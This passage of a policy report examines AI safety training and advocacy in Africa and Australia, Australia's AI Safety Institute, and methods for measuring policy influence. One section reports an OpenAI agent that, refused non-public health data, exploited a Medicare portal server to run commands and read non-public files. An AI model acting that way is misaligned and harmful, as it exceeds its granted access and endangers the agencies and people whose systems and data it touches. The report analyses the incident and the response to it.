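The delay makes the hub's policy target harder to meet, especially if its grant is short. If the hub publishes its recommendations before the second draft, the delay also makes any influence easier to trace, because the two drafts can be compared. According to Mondaq, the general direction is likely to stay the same because the 2024 framework is still in place, so a new provision on safety would stand out. Reuters does not name the members of the review panel, but a seat for someone from the hub would count as consultation.

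### The case for an African institute

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* explains what the hub's leaders want governments to do. Samuel Segun of the Global Center led the white paper. Its 25 authors include Shock and Adams, as well as Abungu of ILINA and Matthew Smith of IDRC, which now helps pay for the hub.

Segun and his co-authors argue that AI can do more damage where institutions are weak, even if fewer people there use it. They use the risk categories of the first *International AI Safety Report* but illustrate them with African cases. Under malicious use, they discuss police facial recognition in Uganda, cloned voices in Ghanaian mobile-money scams, and altered audio in Kenya's 2022 elections. Under malfunctions, they warn about medical and teaching tools trained mostly on American and European data. The systemic risks they describe include the loss of outsourced office work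 and the dumping of discarded computers.

They then show that governments have done little about these risks. The Global Index found evidence of any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed. Kenya was the only one with a government framework, government action and work by other organisations. The data came from 2021 to 2023, so they leave out South Africa's framework and the African Union's continental strategy, both from 2024.

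The white paper recommends five measures:

1. an approach to AI policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable first
2. an African AI Safety Institute
3. public education about AI and its risks
4. an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
5. an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

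The institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks in the region, design policies and help local regulators. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, which is difficult on a continent with less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers. Internationally, it would build on Kenya's seat in the network of safety institutes and present African priorities.

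A shared institute makes sense because few African governments could afford a good one alone. But the white paper doesn't specify a budget, host country or legal basis, or explain how the institute would obtain a model that a developer refused to share. The African Union is not known to have adopted the proposal. The hub can do some of the research and training in the meantime, but it cannot represent governments.

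An annual African Union forum would be poor evidence that the white paper had worked, because the Union's own strategy had called for an annual conference on AI safety a year before the paper came out. The institute and the tests in 25 languages would be better evidence.

### Frontier models or systems already in use

The white paper proposes an institute that covers almost everything, but a small organisation has to choose what to do first. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) makes the strongest case for starting with systems already in use. It counts fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of such systems in the Global South over ten years, and no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms.

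Existing audits found serious problems. One Latin American government used a model to score 3.9 million children for risk, and the auditors concluded that the model mostly detected poverty. In Buenos Aires, a court-ordered examination showed that officials had used a facial recognition system meant for finding fugitives to run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

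Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that AI safety institutes are the wrong bodies to find such problems. The institutes test what frontier models can do, for example in cyberattacks or biology, and have no mandate to check a system after a ministry has installed it. Rich countries also have other forms of scrutiny, but in much of the Global South a frontier-focused institute would be the only form.

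The two work with Eticas, which carries out audits and would benefit if more funders required them. They also overstate their case, since the international network's tests in Kiswahili and other languages are relevant to people who use the tested models now. Their example of a narrow agenda is the first *International AI Safety Report*, but the second, which dropped bias and privacy, fits their complaint better. Still, their figures on missing audits do not depend on these points.

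By contrast, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* holds that frontier models put every country at risk, even if their effects are unequal. A country that uses little AI can still be hit by an engineered pandemic or a spreading cyberattack. A model like OpenAI's Astra would probably find many security flaws in a hospital that runs old software. African governments therefore have a reason to care about decisions made in California about releasing models, and to send delegates who understand those decisions.

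The white paper, however, gives this argument little space. Under its heading on militarisation and "loss of control", it discusses drones, private military companies and terrorist groups. It does not discuss biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control. ILINA's research questions are a better guide to the catastrophic risks on the agenda.

The Global Center is also a founding member of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which focuses more on harms from AI already in use. The network has 15 member organisations, including Brazil's ITS Rio and the Masakhane African Languages Hub. It launched at the India summit in February 2026, with Kenya's technology envoy among the speakers. The members plan to assess AI with affected communities and compare results across regions. They also want to bring this evidence into global debates on safety, so they see work on present harms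 as part of AI safety.

For a hub with perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars a year, AI systems already in use seem a better starting point than frontier models. The people who can fix the systems in use work in African ministries and regulators, and hardly anyone else is checking these systems, whereas the British institute will test frontier models whatever the hub does. The two exceptions are tests in African languages and preparation for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Both concern frontier models, but foreign institutes are unlikely to do enough of either for African countries.

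### Who would be trained, and for whom

The choice of scope affects which students the hub should recruit and where they could work afterwards.

| | Harms from systems in use | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains | Lawyers, statisticians, social scientists, procurement officials | Machine-learning engineers, security specialists, diplomats |
| What they learn | Auditing data and results, data protection law, recording harm with communities | Testing for dangerous capabilities, red-teaming, planning for emergencies |
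| Likely employers | Regulators, ministries, development banks, human rights groups | Safety institutes, testing firms, cybersecurity agencies, foreign ministries |
| Main obstacle | Owners refuse access, and nobody pays for audits | Developers restrict access, and most employers are abroad |

The hub's two honours courses roughly match the two columns. Its project on harms to women belongs in the first column, and its diplomacy curriculum could fit either. Red-teaming belongs partly in both, because someone who can test a chatbot's safeguards in isiZulu can do so for a bank or a safety institute.

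Some of the most useful training is basic. An official who knew that chatbots invent references might have saved South Africa's draft policy from collapse, whereas a capability test on a frontier model would not have.

A lack of jobs could limit the hub in either case. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* emphasises the shortage of skills, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard think that skills develop in response to demand, and that there is no demand because nobody is required to audit a system or pay for an audit. If they are right, 20 graduates would not be enough to create a profession, and some would probably move to London or change field.

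Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development agencies and philanthropists to make an independent audit a condition of their grants. They say no major funder of important AI systems in the Global South does this yet. IDRC and the FCDO could try it in their AI4D network by requiring an audit before a clinic or ministry uses a system they have funded. Audits would take some money away from building systems, but they would give the hub's graduates work in Africa. The new grant condition would also be a change in funders' decisions that outsiders could trace.

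## Australia: local training, policy advocacy and a national AI safety institute

Australia already has a government AI safety institute with its own budget, which Segun and his co-authors want for Africa. It is about as far from the leading developers as Kenya or Argentina, but it is rich and has strong universities, so comparing it with them can help separate the effects of distance from those of poverty. Two small fellowships have trained people there. Good Ancestors, the charity behind one of them, also campaigned for an institute before ministers announced one in November 2025. The charity clearly had access to Parliament, but it is much harder to tell whether it changed the decision, because ministers had several other reasons to create an institute.

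### Seven weeks in a coworking space

The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship ran for seven weeks in the university summer break of early 2022. Participants got talks, some mentoring, social events and desks in a coworking space. The organiser did not know which mentors would be available, so the adverts mostly suggested projects other than research, such as planning a conference or volunteering for a safety organisation. Only one fellow did a research project. The others worked out what to do next, including two about to start doctorates and two considering a career change.

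The organiser learned very late whether the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, would support the programme, and regrets not chasing the fund sooner. The adverts were therefore vague about money, and many possible applicants had probably made other plans for the summer. Covid made recruitment even harder, because New Zealanders faced quarantine when they returned home. The programme accepted everyone who applied, whereas the Bogotá hackathon turned most applicants away.

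The comparison with Bogotá is not quite fair, because far fewer people had heard of AI safety in 2022 and a weekend is a smaller commitment than seven weeks. Still, the organiser lived in a rich country and had to wait on the same small group of donors that BAISH depends on. Local organisers were scarce too. The organiser most wanted two people to take on a project studying how to build up the field in Australia and New Zealand, but the applicants who chose it mostly did so because it was at the top of the list.

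The organiser expects most of the benefit to come from two fellows who were interested in AI safety but had done little about it. They then got careers advice, attended a conference at Stanford and applied for grants. The survey went out a few weeks after the programme ended, and few people replied. All of this falls under the first of the five steps, and the fellows' later jobs are unknown.

Hunter Jay was one of the people who offered backstop funding. He is probably the software engineer of that name who now directs the Sydney AI Safety Space. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, the engineer recalls recommending an Australian AI safety institute to a Senate inquiry in early 2024. If they are the same person, the fellowship's clearest link to national policy is through a backer who was already committed to the subject.

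### Two papers from Good Ancestors' fellows

Good Ancestors writes policy recommendations on long-term risks and helps organise the Australians for AI Safety campaign. Its 2024-25 summer fellowship, a partnership with Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, had seven fellows and a research manager. According to Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship*, they worked in two groups, and each group wrote a paper.

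One paper argues that Pacific island states are vulnerable to AI risks but have more influence together than their size suggests, particularly at the UN. They have already campaigned successfully on climate change, and the fellows think they could form a voting bloc on AI safety in the same way. Twelve of the UN's 193 members are Pacific island countries, so the bloc would have to work mainly by persuading others. It would also need diplomats with time for AI, which small foreign ministries may not have. If a Pacific delegation took up one of the paper's proposals at the UN's session in New York in May 2027, that would be a good sign that the paper was being used.

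The other paper proposes a national institute for AI safety and security, which would bring Australian research together, give the government policy advice and deal with threats to national security. The government could later expand it into a regional body that helps neighbouring countries build their own capacity. Good Ancestors had already proposed a national institute to the Senate in 2024, so that idea did not originate with the fellows. The regional expansion is more distinctive and would be easier to trace to them.

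Good Ancestors names all seven fellows but does not report what they did next.

### How the institute came about

Advocates and the government were both working on the subject for about two years before the announcement.

| Date | Government and Parliament | Advocates and experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Campaigners begin calling for an institute |
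| 2024 | Australia signs the Seoul Declaration and joins the international network of institutes; a Senate committee studies AI from March to November | Good Ancestors and the company Harmony Intelligence testify; more than 40 experts make a joint submission |
| January 2025 | Ed Husic, the industry minister, describes mandatory AI rules as nearly ready | Good Ancestors asks the Treasury for an institute |
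| Before the May 2025 election | Labor, the governing party, promises an institute | |
| After the election | Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton become responsible for AI | Experts write to both, asking for an institute and an AI law |
| November 2025 | Ministers announce the institute on the 25th | An academy of engineers recommends one a week earlier |
| April 2026 | The government replies to the Senate committee | |

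Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI* describes the charity's submission on how to set up an institute that would evaluate advanced systems, promote safety research and work with its foreign counterparts. Soroush Pour, who runs Harmony Intelligence, told the same inquiry that an institute could help create an export industry, according to a release on Medianet.

Good Ancestors then made an economic case to the Treasury. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* argues that AI could be worth between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, but that people worried about safety will be slow to adopt it. The experts who wrote to the new ministers made a similar argument about trust, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*. The economic argument probably suited a finance ministry better than a warning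 about human extinction would have.

All this is good evidence of the third step, at least in Parliament, where a committee heard the charity in person. A submission to the Treasury is weaker evidence, because anyone can send one. In its reply to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) thanked all contributors and did not single anyone out in its overview. The reply came more than four months after the institute was announced, so it records a decision ministers had already made.

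### Who can claim the credit?

Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) presents the institute as a response to calls from the AI safety community since 2023. Jay had also made a recommendation, and is glad that the government acted on part of it. ATSE, the engineers' academy, points out in *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025) that it had recommended an institute in a report the week before.

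The academy's report almost certainly came too late to have any effect. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), which contains ministerial briefs that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released after a freedom-of-information request, shows that staff were already drafting the announcement on 20 November. By 24 November, they were well advanced in planning the institute's structure, computing and recruitment.

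The November brief is the best available evidence of the government's reasons because officials wrote it for ministers before the announcement. It presents the institute as a way to reaffirm commitments that Australia made at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The only consultation it lists is internal, with the National AI Centre and two of the department's own divisions. However, the department blacked out parts of the brief, and the list covers only consultation on the brief itself, so the document does not rule out earlier advice from outsiders.

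The summits explain the policy's direction better than its timing, since Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration two years earlier. Allied governments' institutes probably added some pressure. Australia, like Kenya, belonged to a network of safety institutes without having one of its own, and the network was due to meet in San Diego nine days after the announcement. Campaigners also used the comparison with other countries. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia’s AI Safety Deficit* claims that Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul Declaration that still had no institute.

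Ministers' own plans seem to explain the timing best. The institute fulfilled a promise Labor made before the election, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025). The government announced it a week before a National AI Plan in which safety was a main theme, and Ayres told an interviewer that he was building on Husic's work. The institute may also have been easier to agree on than Husic's mandatory rules, since it cost little and placed no duties on companies. The experts had asked the new ministers for both an institute and an AI law, and in November 2025 they got only the institute.

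Good Ancestors testified the year before the election, so it could still have influenced Labor's promise, but no public evidence shows that it did. The advocates most likely kept the idea under discussion and gave ministers ready-made arguments for something the ministers had other reasons to do. Australia would probably have founded an institute without them, though perhaps later.

Good Ancestors recommended functions similar to those of the British institute, which ministers could have copied directly. But the charity also asked the Senate inquiry for import rules that require safety screening of synthetic DNA, and it would have a stronger claim to influence if Australia adopted such rules. The fellows' regional initiative does not appear in the parts of the briefs that the department released.

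### A small institute without legal powers

The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year from 2029-30. The institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, with four teams that track emerging risks, test advanced models, advise agencies, and follow up on what regulators do about the risks. By February 2026 the department was telling ministers that the institute had no statutory powers and was "not a compliance or enforcement body". The first press reports had suggested a stronger role. Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*, for example, reported that the institute would ensure that AI companies complied with the law.

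The department planned to be testing frontier models itself by 30 April 2026. According to *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026), Charlton called the institute "a national testing capability" in July and gave the most detailed public account yet of its work. He was speaking at an AI safety forum at the University of Sydney, so local researchers had a chance to question him.

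The briefs do not give the number of staff. The budget averages A$7.45 million a year, which would pay for about 37 people if each cost A$200,000 and the institute bought no computing. The British institute gets about A$120 million a year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. That is 16 times as much, for a country with about two and a half times the population. In April 2026 the member of parliament Kate Chaney proposed A$100 million a year for the Australian institute (Chaney (2026), in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*). Australia can afford to spend more, so the institute's size reflects the government's priorities.

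Recruitment could also limit the institute. In late 2025, Good Ancestors polled 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that they were excited about the institute but worried that bureaucracy would deter the best candidates. The charity's contacts with these people could help the institute recruit. Hiring former fellows would be a clear result for local training, but the public record does not show whether the institute has hired any.

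### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

The institute had been running for only a few months when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending and failed to get non-public data from a national health agency. It then found a way to run commands without a password on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

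Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out a timeline from documents that the government gave to Parliament in November, which show that news of the breach travelled slowly. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later. On 15 September they confirmed the fault, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, and took the portal offline.

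Nobody told the AI Safety Institute until 19 September, four days after the Signals Directorate was told. The prompt came from a member of staff in the office of the minister for government services, who asked whether the agency had involved the institute. The agency's security chief replied that it had not, because his team had concentrated on the cyber incident. The minister's representative suggested sending the institute some advice on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Kate Conroy, the institute's general manager, contacted the security chief soon afterwards.

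Services Australia was right to close the hole first, and the Signals Directorate was the right body to help. The breach also raised the question of why a model that had met a refusal went looking for a way around it. The institute existed to answer such questions, but Services Australia had no established habit of asking it. Better training would not have fixed this, but a line in the agency's incident plan might have.

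Distance also left Australia reliant on OpenAI for information about the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. OpenAI held the records of its agent's actions and was spending more than A$717,000 a day searching such records for further incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The institute's average annual budget would cover about ten days of that search.

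Australia's wealth and alliances did give it access to senior executives. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman in person, and Kwon flew in from the United States to testify, whereas a poorer country might have received only the email.

### What changed after the breach

On 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email, Parliament set up the committee that later questioned Kwon (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*), so the committee was not a response to the breach. It also expected to hear from academics and AI safety organisations in the week it questioned Kwon, but Information Age does not name them, so it is unclear whether Good Ancestors was among them.

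The institute's part in the government's review is better documented. The prime minister's department ran the review with several agencies, including the institute, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. The institute's involvement counts as consultation, the third step. The government has not published the full report, so outsiders cannot tell which recommendations, if any, drew on the institute's work.

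The recommendations are also weaker than "accepted in full" suggests, because a government can accept a recommendation to consider a law and still decide against that law. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and another that officials consider changes to criminal law, including an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

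Ministers went further, announcing plans for a regulator that could impose large penalties and for the institute to carry out independent safety assessments of models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This would be a considerable change for the institute, which began the year without legal powers, but Parliament would first have to pass a law that the government plans to introduce in 2027.

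It is unclear how much of this the breach caused. The government had created an Office of AI in July to oversee national AI standards, so some legislation was likely anyway. Charlton said the incident confirmed that the government's priorities were right, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which relays a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC. But Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University told The Straits Times that the standards then in preparation were about data centres and copyright, and did not cover a foreign company's agent entering a government system. If he is right, the breach changed what the law will cover.

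Local experts made sensible suggestions in the press, some of which resemble what followed. Hussain wanted companies to report such breaches within 72 hours, and the government now plans to require rapid notification. But almost anyone would have thought of this rule after OpenAI's long silence. The government was already considering mandatory reporting by the October hearing, where OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. If the bill includes Hussain's 72-hour limit, that would be somewhat better evidence that officials had used his advice.

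Australia's clearest policy change is the plan for a regulator and a stronger institute, and an accident at a Californian company probably did more to prompt it than any training programme. The plan could create the jobs that graduates elsewhere lack. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked of the people who would test the models, "Where are those people in the plan?" Neither of the two fellowships aimed to train such testers.

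## How influence on decisions is measured, and what studies in other policy fields found

Good Ancestors asked for an Australian AI safety institute and ministers later created one, but nobody can observe what ministers would have decided over those two years without the charity. Most of the other programmes have the same problem. Economists and evaluators of development aid have worked on it for much longer than people in AI safety have. In Pakistan and Brazil, economists used lotteries to test whether teaching officials changes what they do.

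### Why asking the graduates is not enough

Programmes usually measure their results by surveying the people who took part. A survey can show whether participants liked the course and where they work now, but it is a poor way to find out whether the course affected their careers, especially when the organisers picked people who were likely to succeed anyway. Missing replies, as after the Bogotá hackathon, also tend to make a programme look more successful than it was, since people with good news are more willing to report it.

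Few programmes track people who did not take part. Condor Camp relied on its Brazilian students' guesses about how they would have fared without it. A comparison group would show how many similar people entered the field in the same year without the programme.

Several programmes can also claim the same person. Condor's South African camp, AI Safety South Africa and the online course that Jaco du Toit took could all truthfully list him as a success, and a funder who supported all three might count three careers instead of one.

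Another problem is that organisers tend to send surveys within weeks, while enthusiasm is high and hardly anyone has had time to change jobs. Policy decisions take even longer than job changes, so a survey from 2024 would not show a student's influence on Brazil's AI bill, which is still unfinished.

### Lotteries and near misses

The most reliable remedy is random assignment. Organisers decide which applicants are good enough, draw lots for the places, and then follow the careers of both those who got in and those who didn't. Because the draw is random, the two groups should be about equally talented and ambitious, so a large difference in their later careers probably comes from the programme.

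Organisers often dislike choosing participants by lottery because they want the best people. They can still admit their strongest applicants outright, reject the unsuitable ones and hold a lottery only for the places in between, where their judgement is least reliable. The result then applies only to borderline applicants, who may gain more or less from a course than the strongest applicants do.

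If organisers don't want to select applicants by lottery, they can compare the people they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. If the pass mark is 70, applicants who scored 69 and 71 are probably much alike. Organisers must record scores before choosing and then stick to the pass mark. This method leaves few people to compare, and some of those rejected will join a similar programme elsewhere, which makes the first programme look less useful than it would if there were no alternative.

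Both methods work well for counting placements because there are many people to compare. They are much less useful for measuring influence on a national law, because researchers can't randomly assign advice when there is only one parliament.

### Tracing a single decision

For single decisions, researchers use process tracing, which means checking every link between the advice and the result. In the invented example of Lucía, a lawyer's paragraph on incident reporting ends up in a law. Comparing dates can rule out her claim to have influenced the law by showing that the draft came before her letter. But if her letter came first, everyone else who wrote before the draft could make the same claim.

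Distinctive wording is stronger evidence. Suppose we initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that Lucía's advice produced the clause. Suppose also that the clause would have a 60 per cent chance of repeating her unusual definition of a serious incident if her advice produced it, and a 3 per cent chance if it didn't. If we then find the definition in the law, we should raise our estimate from 10 to about 69 per cent.

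Now suppose she had only recommended that companies "report serious incidents". Such wording might appear 90 per cent of the time if she was responsible and 60 per cent if she wasn't, so finding it should raise our estimate only to about 14 per cent. All these probabilities are invented, and real investigators rarely know them well, but the contrast shows why a general recommendation to ASEAN or the Australian Treasury is so hard to trace.

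Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, is broader. The analyst writes down how the programme was supposed to change the decision, collects evidence for each stage and then weighs the programme's role against other possible causes. In Australia these included the governing party's election promise, the summits and the example of allied governments. The analyst may conclude that the programme helped but was not necessary, which is often the most realistic answer.

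Contribution analysis depends on judgement, so two careful analysts could weigh the same causes differently, and an analyst paid by the programme has a reason to overstate its influence. Officials may also credit an adviser out of politeness, or deny outside influence because they want the credit themselves. Evaluators can reduce these problems by interviewing people who opposed the decision, and by writing down before the interviews what evidence would count against the programme.

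### An example with 80 applicants

A hypothetical fellowship trains 40 people at $5,000 each, or $200,000 in total. Two years later, ten of them hold relevant posts. The organisers also tracked 40 similar applicants whom they rejected, and six of those do too.

The placement rates are 25 and 15 per cent, a difference of ten percentage points, or four additional placements among 40 trainees. The cost per placement is $20,000 if all ten placements are counted, but $50,000 if only the four that the fellowship apparently produced are counted.

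Even that figure is very uncertain because it is based on so few people. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +27 points.

| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in placement rate | −7 points | 10 points | 27 points |
| Additional placements among 40 trainees | −3 | 4 | 11 |
| Cost per additional placement | no gain to divide by | $50,000 | about $18,000 |

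If the fellowship had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large in its favour about one time in five. Missing replies could also account for the gap, since both groups would have ten placements if the organisers had failed to reach four rejected applicants who held relevant posts.

The organisers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 15 and 25 per cent. The Cape Town fellowship, with ten fellows a year, would take 25 years to train that many. It would be better for several programmes to ask the same questions at the same intervals and pool their answers. This would also show which people had been counted by more than one programme.

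### An early attempt at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor, was one of the first programmes in the field to obtain such an estimate. Its organisers commissioned an impact assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, which published it in January 2024. Arb surveyed past participants and tracked what they did afterwards. It estimated that 5 to 10 per cent had plausibly become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher.

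Together, these ranges imply that the camp spent about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant. The cost per additional researcher therefore depends mostly on the share of participants whose careers the camp changed. If that share were 2 per cent, each additional researcher would have cost $60,000 to $75,000.

The share is also the hardest part to establish, because it rests largely on what participants report about themselves. Condor's survey has the same weakness, although Arb went further by checking careers and turning the answers into a cost. The organisers commissioned the work and had an interest in a good result. That does not make it biased, but an outside funder could reasonably ask for a second estimate that included rejected applicants.

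For comparison, Arb used a grant-maker's records to estimate that a year of training for one person costs about $53,000. The camp looks cheap beside this, but its recruits may later need the year of training as well. Arb acknowledged that its conclusion depended on the quality of the researchers and on one's views about AI safety. Counting additional researchers gives the same weight to someone who writes one minor paper as to someone who designs a test that a developer adopts.

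### Teaching econometrics to Pakistani officials

AI Safety Camp trains researchers, but AI Safety Asia runs a course for officials, which raises the question of whether training changes how people in government make decisions. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) tested this in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* with about 200 people entering Pakistan's civil service. They call the participants "deputy ministers", but these were recruits still at a training academy, who had passed a competitive exam that about 15,000 people take each year.

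Each recruit chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, a textbook on how to tell causes from correlations, and a self-help book that served as the placebo. A lottery weighted towards their choice then decided which book they received, so the researchers accounted for these choices when comparing the groups. Both groups wrote two essays on their book, watched a lecture by one of its authors and discussed it in a workshop. This design separates the effect of the textbook from the effect of prizes, attention and extra work.

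The econometrics group rated quantitative evidence about 1.5 points higher on a five-point scale. They also scored 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's research methods assessment and 0.5 higher in public policy, the latter enough to move an average student to about the 69th percentile. The research methods gain is less impressive, since students who have just studied statistics ought to do better in that subject.

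About six months after the books arrived, the researchers asked the recruits to choose between treating schoolchildren for worms and installing computer labs in a town in Balochistan. They then showed everyone a summary of a randomised trial in which deworming raised hourly earnings by 13 per cent up to 20 years later. The share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 per cent in the econometrics group and hardly changed in the placebo group. The increase in the econometrics group came from people who had expected a smaller benefit.

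Some of this could have been an attempt to please the researchers, but they had guarded against that by suggesting the computer labs to everyone, and the trained recruits went against the suggestion. The recruits had not necessarily made the better choice, because other researchers dispute the long-term benefits of mass deworming. If training makes officials quicker to act on one study, its value depends on the quality of that study.

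The choice between worms and computers was also an exercise. In conference slides with the same title, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) report on the officials' real work a year after the training. Officials who had studied econometrics were twice as likely to recommend funding for the policy with trial evidence, and they recommended three times as much money. Their recommendations for policies without such evidence did not change. This is close to the last of the five steps, but an official's budget request is not a government's decision to spend.

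The one-year result is weaker because Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered their hypotheses late, in December 2022, again under the title *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*. The experiment had begun in October 2020, and their registry entry describes the data on funding requests as already available. Registering this late cannot rule out that researchers picked the most flattering outcome after seeing the data. There is no sign that they did, but Mehmood and colleagues call for replications.

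A second trial, with tax officers, could provide one. By January 2023 the researchers had collected data on 230 officers but had not finished the analysis. Mehmood also does not list the econometrics study among the publications on his website. The same page mentions a newer trial with the same co-authors, on AI education in Pakistan, and a journal has asked them to revise the paper. That trial may prove more relevant to AI safety courses than the first.

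Lotteries are even easier to run for online courses. The Inter-American Development Bank paper *Debiasing Policymakers: The Role of Behavioral Economics Training* covers about 25,000 people who enrolled in a course on behavioural economics. Those who had the training scored 0.6 standard deviations higher on a survey test of decision-making. The bank's *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026) also reports on a randomised trial within an online course. Test scores are evidence only of learning, but trials of this size avoid the problem of the 40 trainees. Apolitical's Government AI Campus has enough learners to run one.

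### Forty-five minutes with Brazilian mayors

A Brazilian experiment came closer to measuring an actual decision. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which held a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. They invited 881 of the 1,818 attending mayors in the study, chosen at random, to an extra session on raising local tax revenue. The other 937 received no invitation.

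In the 45-minute session, a Brazilian instructor told the mayors that reminder letters make more people pay their taxes on time, gave the size of the effect in earlier trials and showed a sample letter. The mayors took home a short printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls and asked whether they sent reminders.

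Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, and they were younger and better educated than the rest. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then adjusted for the share who attended. Comparing attendees with mayors who stayed away would have repeated the mistake of comparing graduates with everyone else. Attending raised the chance that a town sent reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32 per cent.

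That means that for every 100 mayors invited, about four more towns adopted the letters than would have otherwise. If this held for all 881, the sessions changed policy in about 34 towns. This is a large effect for less than an hour's teaching, and it is direct evidence of the fifth step. None of the AI safety programmes has comparable evidence.

The estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be tiny. The interviewers reached someone in 81 per cent of the towns and relied on what officials told them. But tax officials gave answers similar to the mayors', and the session had no effect on electronic purchasing, which it had not covered. Both findings make it less likely that officials were merely trying to sound good.

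What persuaded the mayors is less clear. Hjort and colleagues interpret the result as an effect of research findings, but they acknowledge that some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, or that a plain recommendation might have worked as well. The hosts were also a trusted national association and well-known universities, and officials would not listen as readily to a new AI safety group.

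In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, responded to evidence. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. About a quarter did not change their minds at all after reading a result. The others gave more weight to larger studies, but much less than they should according to statistical theory. A study with 10.9 times as many participants as another received only 1.8 times the relative weight.

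This should worry anyone who brings officials a striking result from a few dozen people, because they may take it too seriously.

The two countries' results also conflict on whether people need training before they respond to research. Brazilian officials responded without any training, but untrained Pakistani recruits ignored the research. The mayors in Brazil had an instructor, a sample letter and a problem they wanted to solve, while the recruits had a short paragraph that contradicted an earlier suggestion. If this explains the different results, a good briefing at the right moment might achieve as much as a long course. Nobody has directly compared briefings with courses on an AI policy.

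### £15.7 million to help governments use research

Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence (BCURE) was a much larger attempt to change how governments work. Britain's Department for International Development spent £15.7 million on it between 2013 and 2017. Its six projects operated in about a dozen countries in Africa and Asia. According to Itad's *How can capacity building improve how policy makers use evidence?* (2018), they combined training and mentoring with exchanges between countries, policy discussions and technical help on guidelines.

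DFID paid the consultancy Itad for an independent evaluation, which Vogel and Punton (2018) wrote up as *Final Evaluation of the Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence (BCURE) Programme*. They took a "realist" approach, examining how an activity works, for whom and in what circumstances. A realist evaluator might suggest, for example, that a workshop changes an official's habits only if a superior asks for evidence afterwards, then look for cases that confirm or contradict this. According to a 2020 summary of the *Final Evaluation*, the evaluators interviewed more than 500 people over three years.

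The main finding of the BCURE evaluations is that a lack of skills is only one of the things that stop governments from using evidence. Itad's *BCURE Evaluation* (2018) calls the use of evidence "inherently political". The summary *Evaluation of Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence* (2020) lists fragmented institutions, shortages of money, inexperienced civil servants and corruption among the obstacles. It also notes that many of the countries studied had begun reforms that gave outsiders an opportunity to get involved.

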